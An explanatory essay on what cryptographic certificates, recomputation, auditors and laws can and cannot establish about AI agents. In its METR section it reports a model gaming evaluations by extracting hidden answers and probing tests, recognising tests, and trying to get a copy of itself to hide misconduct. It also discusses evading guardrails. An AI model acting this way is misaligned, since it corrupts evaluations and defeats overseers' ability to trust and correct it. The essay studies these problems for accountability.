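The June specification lists CEP's status as "designed, not activated". Before a result has any effect on the network, MolTrust must anchor the thresholds it has already fixed, without depending on a single ledger. It must also build the registry of relying parties, add a signal that shows whether the convention is in force, and support anchoring on several ledgers.

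Kroehl calls the mechanism "demonstrable" on a test network and says the five-condition calculation runs. His paper doesn't report test results, such as how many parties took part or how many clusters they formed. Twelve volunteers and a published data set would be enough to test whether outsiders get the same answer.

The registry is still small. In April 2026 it had 54 agents and 57 endorsements, and in June Kroehl still described its size as dozens. The specification withholds an agent's score until three different endorsers have vouched for it, so 57 endorsements could give a regular score to at most 19 agents. Even if all of them were relying parties, CEP would be far from its target of 101. (The paper also mentions 44,355 agents, but those are entries that MolTrust's software has indexed from ERC-8004 registries, and they needn't have joined MolTrust.)

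With so few endorsements, the cluster test can detect little more than identical sets of endorsers. Two agents with at most four endorsers each have a similarity above 0.8 only if their endorsers are the same. Kroehl plans to study the threshold properly once there are more than 200 agents.

MolTrust has already had problems with permanent anchors for its own documents. According to its integrity page, the company anchored the hash of the first version of Kroehl's earlier paper but did not preserve the file, and it couldn't simply recreate the file because the software that produced the PDF doesn't give identical output each time. Another anchor points to a document labelled version 0.8 that contains the text of version 0.7. To its credit, MolTrust disclosed both problems, and it now uses a repeatable process to build its specifications. But because a company can lose its own paper within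 months, a consortium shouldn't rely on one company to keep its evidence for ten years.

The MolTrust publications page still listed the June paper as the current version in October 2026. The specification had reached version 0.10 by then, but the page described only one addition, a feature for tracing leaked credentials, and mentioned no change to CEP.

Nobody outside Kroehl's company seems to have assessed CEP yet. In April, Kroehl reported that nobody had carried out a third-party security audit or a deliberate Sybil attack on the registry, and in June he still listed an independent audit and large-scale Sybil testing as future work. The paper reports that two outside programs could verify MolTrust's signed documents, but those tests covered file formats and signatures, not the five conditions. Kroehl has invited outsiders to recompute the predicate and examine its parameters, but they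 will first need the missing weights, minimum score and filter.

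## What a passed check says about the agent

Ines runs a dental practice and is thinking of hiring the operator of Anna's purchasing agent. The operator sends her the agent's certificate for September. The agent completed 600 purchases that month, all for $150 or less, and never opened the shop's administration pages. Ines downloads the record, compares it with the ledger and runs the rule herself, and everything passes. But she wants to know whether she can trust the agent with her practice's money, which is a much broader question than the one she has just answered.

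### Six steps from the record to the agent

Ines has to accept six statements to conclude that she can trust the agent. Each could be false even if those above it in the table are true.

| Statement | What could make it false | Does recomputation support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The record is unaltered | The operator edited it | Yes, back to the time of the anchor |
| The record is complete and true | The operator left out a purchase, or a courier reported a false delivery | No, though numbering, second signatures and bank statements help |
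| The declared program ran | The operator substituted a cheaper model | Only if Ines can repeat the run; otherwise she needs a proof or a signed statement |
| The agent met the rule | One purchase cost $151 | Yes, for the purchases in the record |
| The rule was a good one | It ignores whether the goods were overpriced | No |
| The agent will behave this way elsewhere and after its next update | Dental supplies differ from stationery, or the operator changes the model | No |

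Suppose Ines considers each statement 95% likely, given that the ones above it are true. The chance that all six are true is then $0.95^6 \approx 0.74$. Recomputing the hash and the rule makes two of them nearly certain, which raises that chance to $0.95^4 \approx 0.81$. But if she sees only a 60% chance that the agent will behave the same way in her practice, checking September's record can't raise the overall chance above 60%. These numbers are invented, but they show why she should put her remaining effort into what she can't check from the record.

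### Proof that a safety filter ran

Some operators advertise a guardrail, a program that inspects an agent's messages or actions and blocks the ones it classifies as unsafe. Customers usually can't tell whether the guardrail is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for an operator to prove that it is running without revealing the agent's private instructions.

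The operator puts a published guardrail inside a trusted execution environment, together with a small program that carries every message to and from the agent. The environment hashes this software as it starts, and only then does the operator load the secret agent. If $x$ is the user's message and $r$ the reply, the software computes

$$d = \text{Hash}(x, r),$$

and the environment signs a statement containing both $d$ and the hash of the software. Besides the usual checks of the signature and the software's hash, the user recomputes $d$ from the message and reply on her screen.

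The researchers built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the model and a protected environment in Amazon's cloud. They changed a line of the guardrail in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed statement in 100, and the reply in another 100. Verification caught all 210 changes. This is good evidence that the software makes its comparisons correctly, but the researchers didn't attack the hardware, and users still have to trust Amazon's keys.

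The guardrails and replies took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server. Producing a signed statement added about a tenth of a second, and checking one took five milliseconds. The server cost only $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month, but this was 18.5 times as much as the ordinary one because the protected environment needs far more memory.

The researchers tested Llama Guard 3, a guardrail model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. It caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 13% of the examples it labelled safe were unsafe. A proof would be as valid for the wrong labels as for the right ones, because it shows that the guardrail ran, not that it judged correctly.

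Because the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest operator can privately test different wordings until a harmful message gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof alongside false advice. The agent, which the operator keeps secret, might also bypass the guardrail by running commands inside the protected environment, so Jin and colleagues suggest letting the operator load only text instructions. They warn that a proof of this kind "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety".

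### Following a fixed procedure

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) makes a strong case for proving that somebody followed a procedure, even when the procedure might be bad. It considers government and business decisions, such as which taxpayers to audit. A person selected for an audit may wonder whether an official applied a rule or chose her on a whim. Publishing the rule doesn't settle this, because the tax office could publish one rule and use another. Logs don't settle it either, unless somebody can show that they accurately record what the program did.

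Kroll and colleagues want authorities to prove procedural regularity, meaning that they made every decision under an announced set of rules and applied those rules consistently. They put this first because examining a rule for bias is pointless if nobody can establish which rule produced the decision. They also cite a radiation therapy machine that regulators approved based on the manufacturer's claims. A subtle bug in the machine's software led to six accidents and three deaths.

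People who check only their own cases will miss a lot. If the stationery shops' gateway admits an agent against the gateway's rules, the agent's operator has no reason to complain, and discrimination may be visible only across hundreds of applications. The proof therefore has to cover all the decisions. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, a talk abstract from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, describes a protocol that does this with commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. Its audit logs let the public verify that the same policy governed every decision. The policy can stay partly secret, which matters for tax audits because cheats could otherwise plan around it.

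A bad procedure can pass all of these checks. Suppose the shops' charter excludes every agent less than two years old. The gateway applies the rule to everyone and each check passes, but the shops have locked out new competitors. Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity doesn't guarantee good policy. The same techniques can prove compliance with some fairness rules, such as a rule that a lender must ignore applicants' race. But the lender can still discriminate if it relies on postcodes in a segregated city.

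Anna's spending rule would also allow the agent to buy 600 boxes of pens at $140 each from the operator's cousin. Gabbay calls this the specification gap and argues that mathematics and cryptography can't close it. Someone has to ask what the rule is supposed to prevent, then look for harmful purchases it would permit.

### How the scoring rule decides the result

Certificates that report test scores also depend on how to count awkward results. Suppose an operator gives its agent 20 shopping tasks and needs a score of 70%. The agent completes 12 properly, fails 4, and for the other 4 finds the file of expected answers and copies them.

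| Treatment of the four copied answers | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 12 of 20, or 60% | Fail |
| Leave them out | 12 of 16, or 75% | Pass |
| Count them as successes | 16 of 20, or 80% | Pass |

Anyone can recompute all three scores from the same record. An operator that chooses the scoring rule after seeing the results can therefore get a pass without changing any data.

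METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) reports that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

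| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. Discarding the cheating left no data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. Depending on the scoring rule, GPT-5.6 Sol could rank slightly below or far above Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had reached at least 16 hours in an earlier test.

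Fixing the scoring rule in advance stops the operator from choosing the most convenient one, but someone still has to decide which attempts were cheating. According to METR, the wording of the tasks and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats. A certificate should therefore be published with the transcripts, the labels, and the score under each reasonable rule. If the agent passes under all of them, the choice of rule doesn't matter. The shopping agent passes under only two, so I would call its result inconclusive.

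METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. That judgement is reasonable, but nobody could have reached it by rerunning the time-horizon calculation.

### Agents that recognise a test

In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and reduce their emissions only during them. The test results were accurate, but the cars polluted more on the road. An AI agent might also behave differently in tests, without anyone programming it to, if it can tell from the task that it is being tested.

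METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. This is evidence that a current model can notice that it is being tested. METR doesn't say how often this happened or that it improved the model's behavior, which included quite open cheating.

METR found that openness somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. But the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. If a future model showed far less bad behaviour, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. Finding out whether it had would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release tests don't provide.

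A passed test is harder to interpret if agents can recognise the test. Suppose that 20 out of 200 agents would, when nobody is looking, steer customers to shops that pay commission. Every honest agent passes the test. It catches nine out of ten of the dishonest agents if they don't recognise it, and none if they do.

| Bad agents that recognise the test | Bad agents that pass | All agents that pass | Share of certified agents that are bad |
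|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 182 | 1.1% |
| Half | 11 | 191 | 5.8% |
| All | 20 | 200 | 10% |

In the last case, Ines learns nothing from the certificate, since 10% of the agents were bad before the test. Recomputing the scores would not reveal this, because all three sets would be correct.

Records of ordinary work have an advantage here. When Anna's agent bought pens on 12 September, the purchase was real and nobody had yet decided whether to examine it. If the scheme draws its sample from the committed record afterwards, the agent can't behave well only when it is being checked. It might behave well all the time because every purchase is logged, but then the customers get what they wanted. This works only for conduct that a log captures and a rule can judge. Finding out how an agent responds to a fraudulent shop it has never encountered probably requires a staged test, and the certificate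 should then describe how realistic that test was.

### Using September to predict October

Even a truthful record of real purchases supports only a limited prediction. With no violations in 600 purchases, the bound that the sampling test used gives, at 95% confidence, a violation rate of at most

$$1-0.05^{1/600} \approx 0.5\%.$$

At that rate, the next 600 purchases would include about three violations. The calculation also assumes that the next purchases resemble the last ones and that the same software makes them.

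Ines would be buying dental supplies, which often cost more than pens, so her agent would come up against the limit much more often. If nearly all of September's orders were for about $30, the record contains almost no evidence of what the agent does when an item costs $155. Ines could ask the operator how many times the agent tried to exceed the limit in September and whether the software blocked it each time, because she would learn more from twenty blocked attempts than from 600 cheap purchases.

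If the operator replaces the model on 1 October, September's purchases are evidence about the old model. A designer can reduce this problem by having a separate program enforce the spending limit. If that program stays the same and every payment passes through it, the evidence that it blocks purchases over the limit still applies after the model changes. Evidence about the agent's choices within the limit does not carry over in the same way.

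### Five features in April, four in June

An anchor can preserve a claim that its author later revises. In April 2026, Kroehl (2026), in *MolTrust*, compared his system with the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), a design by a researcher named Prakash for delegating authority to agents. Prakash lists five features that a complete system needs:

- Anyone can verify a delegation with public keys.
- An agent can pass on part of its authority but never more than it has.
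- Policies can express complex conditions along a chain of delegations.
- The system works with the main protocols that agents use to communicate.
- Completed work leaves a record that nobody can secretly alter.

Kroehl claimed that MolTrust had all five. In his June paper, Kroehl claims four and lists the policy feature as an open item.

MolTrust's policies match patterns in web addresses and check fixed limits. AIP uses Datalog, a logic language that can combine conditions, as in "the agent may spend over $150 if Anna's manager has approved the shop and no cheaper shop has the item". In April, Kroehl conceded that his approach was weaker but still counted the feature as present. In June, he described the same pattern matching but no longer counted the feature as present. The pattern matching seems not to have changed, so the difference comes from how he scored it.

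The April paper also reports five successful tests that anyone can repeat. Three check that authority narrows as it passes down a chain, one checks that a prohibition overrides a permission, and one checks that an agent can't give another agent more authority than it has itself. None checks complex policies or the records of completed work.

MolTrust has anchored the April paper and lists it on its integrity page without mentioning the lower count. Someone who hashes the file will get a match and may conclude that the claim still stands. MolTrust does explain there that the page covers only whether a file is identical to the anchored version. The company is less careful in its marketing. In an April blog post, MolTrust (2026) followed the claim of all five features with "In production. With real partners. Anchored on Base L2." In a second post that day comparing the two systems, MolTrust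 (2026) repeated the claim but acknowledged that AIP's policies are more expressive.

Issuers need a way to correct the claims in certificates. They could keep a signed list of withdrawn and revised claims, and the checking program could consult it before reporting a pass, much as it does with a list of revoked credentials. A checker who finds a matching hash but can't reach the list should report the claim's current status as unknown.

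### Narrow claims and broad readings

Narrow claims are still useful because an operator that advertises a guardrail but never runs it can't produce the proof that an honest competitor can. Jin and colleagues expect honest developers to gain customers this way, because people could compare agents by their proofs instead of their advertising. They have no sales data to support this, and the comparison works only if the operators prove the same thing. Ines can't, for example, rank an agent with a proven spending limit against one with a proven toxicity filter.

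Cheating also leaves more evidence, because an operator that omits a $151 purchase can't later replace the anchored record with a better one. Kroll and colleagues want designers to build in this kind of evidence from the start so that later investigators have it to use. MolTrust's anchors likewise prevent the company from quietly editing the April paper to claim four features. Zwicker adds that a system that verifies only one thing is easier to audit and to combine with others, because there is less in it to trust.

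Jin and colleagues worry that users will trust an agent because it has a valid proof, even though the proof doesn't cover the agent's safety. This could easily happen in their own demonstration, where a user of the messaging app Telegram asks an agent for its proof before trusting its advice. The proof can confirm that a guardrail ran, but not that the advice is good, which is what the user wants to know.

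The researchers didn't test how people interpret these proofs, so their work doesn't show how common the mistake would be. I think the worry is justified, because most customers have neither the time nor the knowledge to study a guardrail's error rates. Jin and colleagues suggest that users accept only guardrails that the research community considers best practice. That would help, but users would be relying on the community's judgement.

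If a merchant's program looks only for a field that reads `certified: true`, it will ignore any exceptions stated elsewhere in the certificate. The field should name the rule, as in `spending_limit_v3: passed`, and the program should reject a certificate for any rule it did not request.

### Wording a certificate

The most useful change is to replace adjectives with a description of the check.

| Tempting wording | Wording that matches the evidence |
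|---|---|
| Tamper-proof records | The record matches the hash anchored on 1 October 2026 |
| Guardrail-protected and safe | Llama Guard 3 checked this reply; it missed 46% of unsafe examples in one test |
| Fully conforms to AIP | Passed five published tests of delegation and denial rules |
| Time horizon of 11.3 hours | 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, over 270 if it counts as success; neither estimate is robust |

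The limits of a claim should appear next to it, where readers will see them. A good example is METR, which opens its report by disclosing that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text, and which tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

If the operator has compared its log with the payment provider's statement and published both, the full certificate for Anna's agent might read as follows.

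| Part | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | From 1 to 30 September 2026, every completed purchase in the published record cost $150 or less, and the record contains no completed request for an administration page. |
| Rule | Spending rule, version 3. The operator anchored its hash on 28 August. The hash covers the checking program and its test cases. |
| Record | The operator anchored the record's hash on 1 October. Two named archives will supply the record until 30 September 2027. |
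| Sources | The operator wrote the log. The payment provider's statement lists the same 600 purchases and prices. Nobody has looked for purchases made by other means. |
| Software | The operator declares the model, instructions and tools listed here. Nobody has verified that they chose the purchases. |
| Not checked | Whether Anna wanted the goods, whether they arrived, whether they were good value, and how the agent behaves in other shops. |
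| Validity | This certificate describes September only. It lapses if neither archive can supply the record. Check the issuer's list of corrections before relying on it. |

An operator that wants one sentence for its website could use: "In September 2026, this agent's published record shows no purchase over $150."

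## Where auditors and regulators are still needed

Suppose Ines hires the operator and later discovers that her agent has been buying gloves at $140 a box from a company owned by the operator's cousin, when other suppliers charge $60. Every purchase cost less than $150, so the certificate still passes. Ines wants somebody to confirm who owns the supplier, decide whether the operator cheated her, withdraw the certificate and get her money back. She can't do any of this by rerunning the check.

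### Six jobs of a certifying authority

| Job | What a public check can do | What still needs a person or institution |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the rule | Show when the rule changed, and test a new rule on old records | Deciding what the rule should prevent |
| Obtaining private facts | Expose documents that changed after the operator committed to them | Demanding documents and questioning staff |
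| Judging what no predicate covers | Let outsiders compare published decisions | Deciding whether a price was unfair |
| Hearing appeals | Settle errors of calculation | Settling disputed facts and the meaning of the rule |
| Revoking | Apply automatic grounds, such as expiry or missing data | Deciding whether misconduct justifies withdrawal |
| Bearing liability | Pay out a deposit when a program detects a violation | Deciding who caused a loss, and making them pay for it |

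A public check can handle the mechanical parts of appeals, revocation and compensation. It can also make rule-making, investigation and judgement easier to supervise, but somebody still has to do them.

Old records can help with choosing a rule. Ines might propose that no item may cost more than 25% above the cheapest approved supplier's price. If she has those prices, she can run the rule over September's 600 purchases to see which it would have blocked, but she still has to decide whether 25% is reasonable.

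Private facts are harder to check because the operator has no duty to show outsiders private records, such as a relative's company papers. MolTrust also relies on someone with access to private information. For its strongest identity credential, a recognised firm checks a developer's identity and attests to the check without revealing the developer's name. The registry's operator decides which firms to recognise. A merchant can verify the firm's signature but has to trust the registry's operator, who in effect acts as an accreditor, to choose the firms.

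MolTrust also relies on outsiders for appeals. Its registry records a disputed deal without assigning fault. After a court, an arbitrator or a procedure agreed by contract confirms a violation, the registry's operator signs a permanent record of it. If an adjudicator later reverses the decision, the registry must publish the reversal and stop counting the violation in the agent's score. The specification doesn't define how adjudication works.

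Another part of the specification creates an "immutable violation record" whenever the evaluator refuses an action, and doesn't mention an adjudicator. Anna's agent could get such a record for the €80 order that the software refused only because her rule had no exchange rate. A designer should give automatic refusals and adjudicated violations different names, and lower an agent's score only for the adjudicated ones.

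MolTrust's registry signs a list of revoked credentials, and anyone can verify the signature. But the registry may revoke a credential for a policy violation, and the signature doesn't show that a violation occurred. If the registry published its reason for each revocation, outsiders could at least notice whether it treated its competitors' agents more harshly than its own.

A program can handle simple compensation. It could hold a $5,000 deposit from the operator and pay Ines if the record contains a $151 purchase. But the glove purchase broke no rule, so the program would pay nothing. If Ines bought 100 boxes, she overpaid by $8,000, which is more than the deposit.

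### An audit that missed the silicone

Conventional auditors have the power to examine private records, but they don't always use it. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved kind. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved PIP's quality system under EU medical-device law.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. Schmitt argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was using the wrong silicone.

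TÜV replied that PIP had deceived it and that its job was to assess the quality system, not to test implants. The court held that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but must act if it has evidence that a device may not comply. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim. In 2021, a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in a case that other patients had brought.

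Public records might have exposed this fraud. To use invented figures, suppose PIP reported making 100,000 implants containing 300 millilitres each, which would require 30,000 litres of approved silicone, but signed supplier records showed that it had bought only 10,000. Anyone could then have seen that something was wrong without visiting the factory. But somebody would first have had to require PIP to publish its production figures and its suppliers to confirm the purchases. The patients also needed a court to decide whether TÜV owed them anything, and the German and French courts reached different results.

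### What the law requires in late 2026

| Law or framework | When it applies | Role of recomputable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: conformity assessment | 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Supports |
| EU AI Act: logging | Same dates | Can satisfy much of the duty if the log contains the required events |
| EU AI Act: human oversight | Same dates | Supports, but a person must do the overseeing |
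| Illinois SB 315: independent audit | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if later | Supports, but cannot replace the auditor |
| California SB 813: designated verifiers | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Could be one of a verifier's methods; the law requires nobody to hire one |
| California AB 1405: register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | Irrelevant to registration; may support the audit |
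| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Could support a company's claims; no legal duty |
| Singapore's framework for agents | January 2026 | Supports identity and audit trails |
| NIST's work on agent identity | Under way since February 2026 | No duty yet to satisfy |

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk, which include recruitment and credit scoring but not buying pens. Suppose Ines also uses an agent to rank applicants for a job at her practice. The company that develops the software and sells it under its own name is the provider, and Ines, who uses it in her work, is the deployer.

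An amending law postponed the high-risk duties to the dates in the table, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). From those dates, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment before selling the software. For recruitment software, the provider does this without an outside certifier. The law doesn't require any independent party to repeat the tests, so test results that outsiders can recompute would be particularly valuable. They would not replace the provider's documentation of its risks and quality controls.

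Recomputation fits the logging duty best. The system must automatically record events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation, and both provider and deployer must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act does not require them to anchor the logs or make them public. Anchoring would help an inspector detect later changes, but data-protection law would stop Ines from simply publishing her applicants' files.

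### Whose duty is human oversight?

Kroehl compares a verification protocol with a certificate authority, a company that issues certificates for websites. The authority lets anyone verify a certificate but doesn't run the sites or supervise each visit. He argues that MolTrust similarly supplies evidence, while the relying party that uses the protocol to control its agents has the duty of human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act.

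This is only partly right, because Article 14 covers how a high-risk system is designed. The provider must build it so that people can understand its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If Ines uses MolTrust to control her recruitment agent, she has a duty of oversight as the agent's deployer. The provider also has a duty, and neither can fulfil theirs by pointing to a signed verdict.

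"Relying party" is not a role under the Act. A merchant who accepts an order from Anna's agent relies on its certificate, but he is not the agent's provider or deployer because he doesn't supply or operate it. A designer should write down who fills each legal role and not assume that the protocol's terms match the law's.

MolTrust may also have duties. Under Article 25, a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on the information and help it will give, unless it releases the component under a free and open-source licence. This rule could apply if a provider builds MolTrust's signed verdicts into a recruitment system.

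The comparison with certificate authorities also suggests that MolTrust needs more supervision than Kroehl infers from it. Browser makers require certificate authorities to undergo yearly audits and revoke faulty certificates within days, and can stop accepting certificates from any that fail to comply. EU law makes certificate authorities liable for damage they cause by negligently breaching their legal duties. If MolTrust is like a certificate authority, relying parties should ask who audits it, who can remove it and who pays for its mistakes.

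### Illinois requires an auditor

Illinois's SB 315 applies to companies that train the most powerful AI models, not to firms that run purchasing agents on them. Its audit requirement covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to train a model. Comparable laws in California and New York don't require such an audit, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

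The engrossed bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to have an independent audit every year. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the same core duty from the enacted law, to hire "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance." Under the engrossed text, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted material, although the developer may require the auditor to read it on site and may restrict note-taking.

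The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report. A program can't make these judgements, and a public record would not satisfy the requirement to hire an independent person or firm.

Cryptographic commitments could still make the audit easier to supervise. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report, and the unredacted copies that officials hold are exempt from public-records requests. The auditor could salt and hash each paragraph of the full report, put the hashes in a Merkle tree and sign the root. Readers could then confirm that every visible paragraph came from the signed report, but they could not tell whether the developer had good reasons to hide the others.

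The developer must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one has occurred. If it anchored an internal description of the incident on Monday, it couldn't credibly tell the attorney general that it first learned of the incident the following Friday. But an anchor wouldn't expose a developer that knew on Saturday and waited until Monday to write anything down.

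The law also requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This helps software find and compare the claims. To recompute them, outsiders would also need the tests and underlying data.

### California regulates the auditors

California's SB 813 creates a framework that the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes as voluntary. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text that the governor approved on 9 September. By January 2028, a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The grounds it is to consider include conflicts of interest and material misrepresentations in audit reports. Applicants must describe their metrics and methods, so an organisation could propose to recompute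 a developer's test results.

The law also treats an audit under one of its standards as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records an earlier version that would have required courts to presume that a developer took reasonable care if its model held a designated body's certification at the time of the injury, though the injured person could have rebutted that presumption.

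The enacted wording is a better model for certificates based on recomputation. A passed spending check is relevant if Ines claims that her agent exceeded its limit, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent overpaid for gloves. If she complained about the price, a presumption of reasonable care would make her argue against a certificate that never covered it.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without being registered. Auditors must give the client a report with a signed and dated statement that they followed the law. People can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

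SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses controls needed for compliance with state law. A merchant who reruns Anna's spending check for himself would probably not be conducting a covered audit, but a company that recomputes records for clients and sells the result as proof of legal compliance might be.

### Voluntary promises and guidance

President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a breach brings no legal penalty. Public evidence would therefore be useful, but only once a company makes a specific claim. If a company promised to publish its auditor's report by 1 March, for example,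 outsiders could check whether it did, but they couldn't recompute whether its internal controls are good enough.

Singapore published its framework for agents in January 2026. Kroehl writes that it "requires" each agent to have a verifiable digital identity and an audit trail showing who authorised its actions. Signed credentials and anchored logs would support both. But "requires" is too strong, because the framework is guidance, not a statute.

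NIST started an initiative on standards for AI agents in February. According to a related concept paper described by Kroehl, organisations often treat agents as generic service accounts, without separate identities or controls. If five agents share one account, a log can show what the account did but not which agent did it. This work may lead to standards that a certificate could cite, but the concept paper is not binding.

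### What an authority adds, and what it costs

The best argument for doing without an authority is that authorities often fail in ways outsiders can't see. In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The payment can't depend on the audit's result, which removes the crudest incentive, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again next year. An earlier version of California's AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of an audit. The enacted bill's summary mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job while taking part in the audit.

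Regulators' powers also stop at national borders. If the operator is in one country, the registry in another and Ines in a third, there may be no single regulator with power over all of them. Ines can rerun a public check from anywhere, without having to persuade an official that her case deserves attention.

A customer who is misled by a certificate may have nobody to pursue. Whoever wrote the certification rule never promised that it would prevent overcharging, the ledger only stored a hash, and she did the recomputation herself. She might have a contract claim against the operator if she knows who the operator is, but a decentralised identifier doesn't give her a name or an address for a lawsuit.

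Having a regulator doesn't guarantee compensation either. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, injured people have no right to sue under it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a company with the minimum revenue of $500 million, those penalties are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue. A scheme therefore needs a separate promise to compensate injured people, made by a party with enough money or insurance to keep it.

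### A rule of thumb for three settings

For low-value dealings, recomputation and a spending cap are usually enough. Suppose a firm's agents make 100,000 purchases a year at 30 cents each, or $30,000 in total. If 1% go wrong, the firm loses $300, so a $5,000 audit would cost far more than it could save. The firm should check a sample automatically and stop dealing with any seller that fails. It needs a human investigator only if losses rise or one seller could cheat thousands of customers at once.

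A consortium of rivals should use recomputation for its shared rules and appoint an authority for the rest. The twelve stationery shops could let every member recheck admissions. Their charter could name an arbitrator who can hear appeals and suspend a member. They should choose the arbitrator before the first dispute and require deposits large enough to cover a likely loss. An outside auditor, whom no single shop could choose or dismiss, could examine private records when the arbitrator asks.

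When an agent is put to a regulated high-risk use, legal duties come first. Before letting an agent rank job applicants, an employer should get the provider's conformity documents, appoint a trained person who can overrule the agent, and find out where rejected applicants can complain. Recomputable logs can then help that person and any inspector see what the agent did. If no provider will accept responsibility for the system, the employer should not use it, even if it passes every public check.
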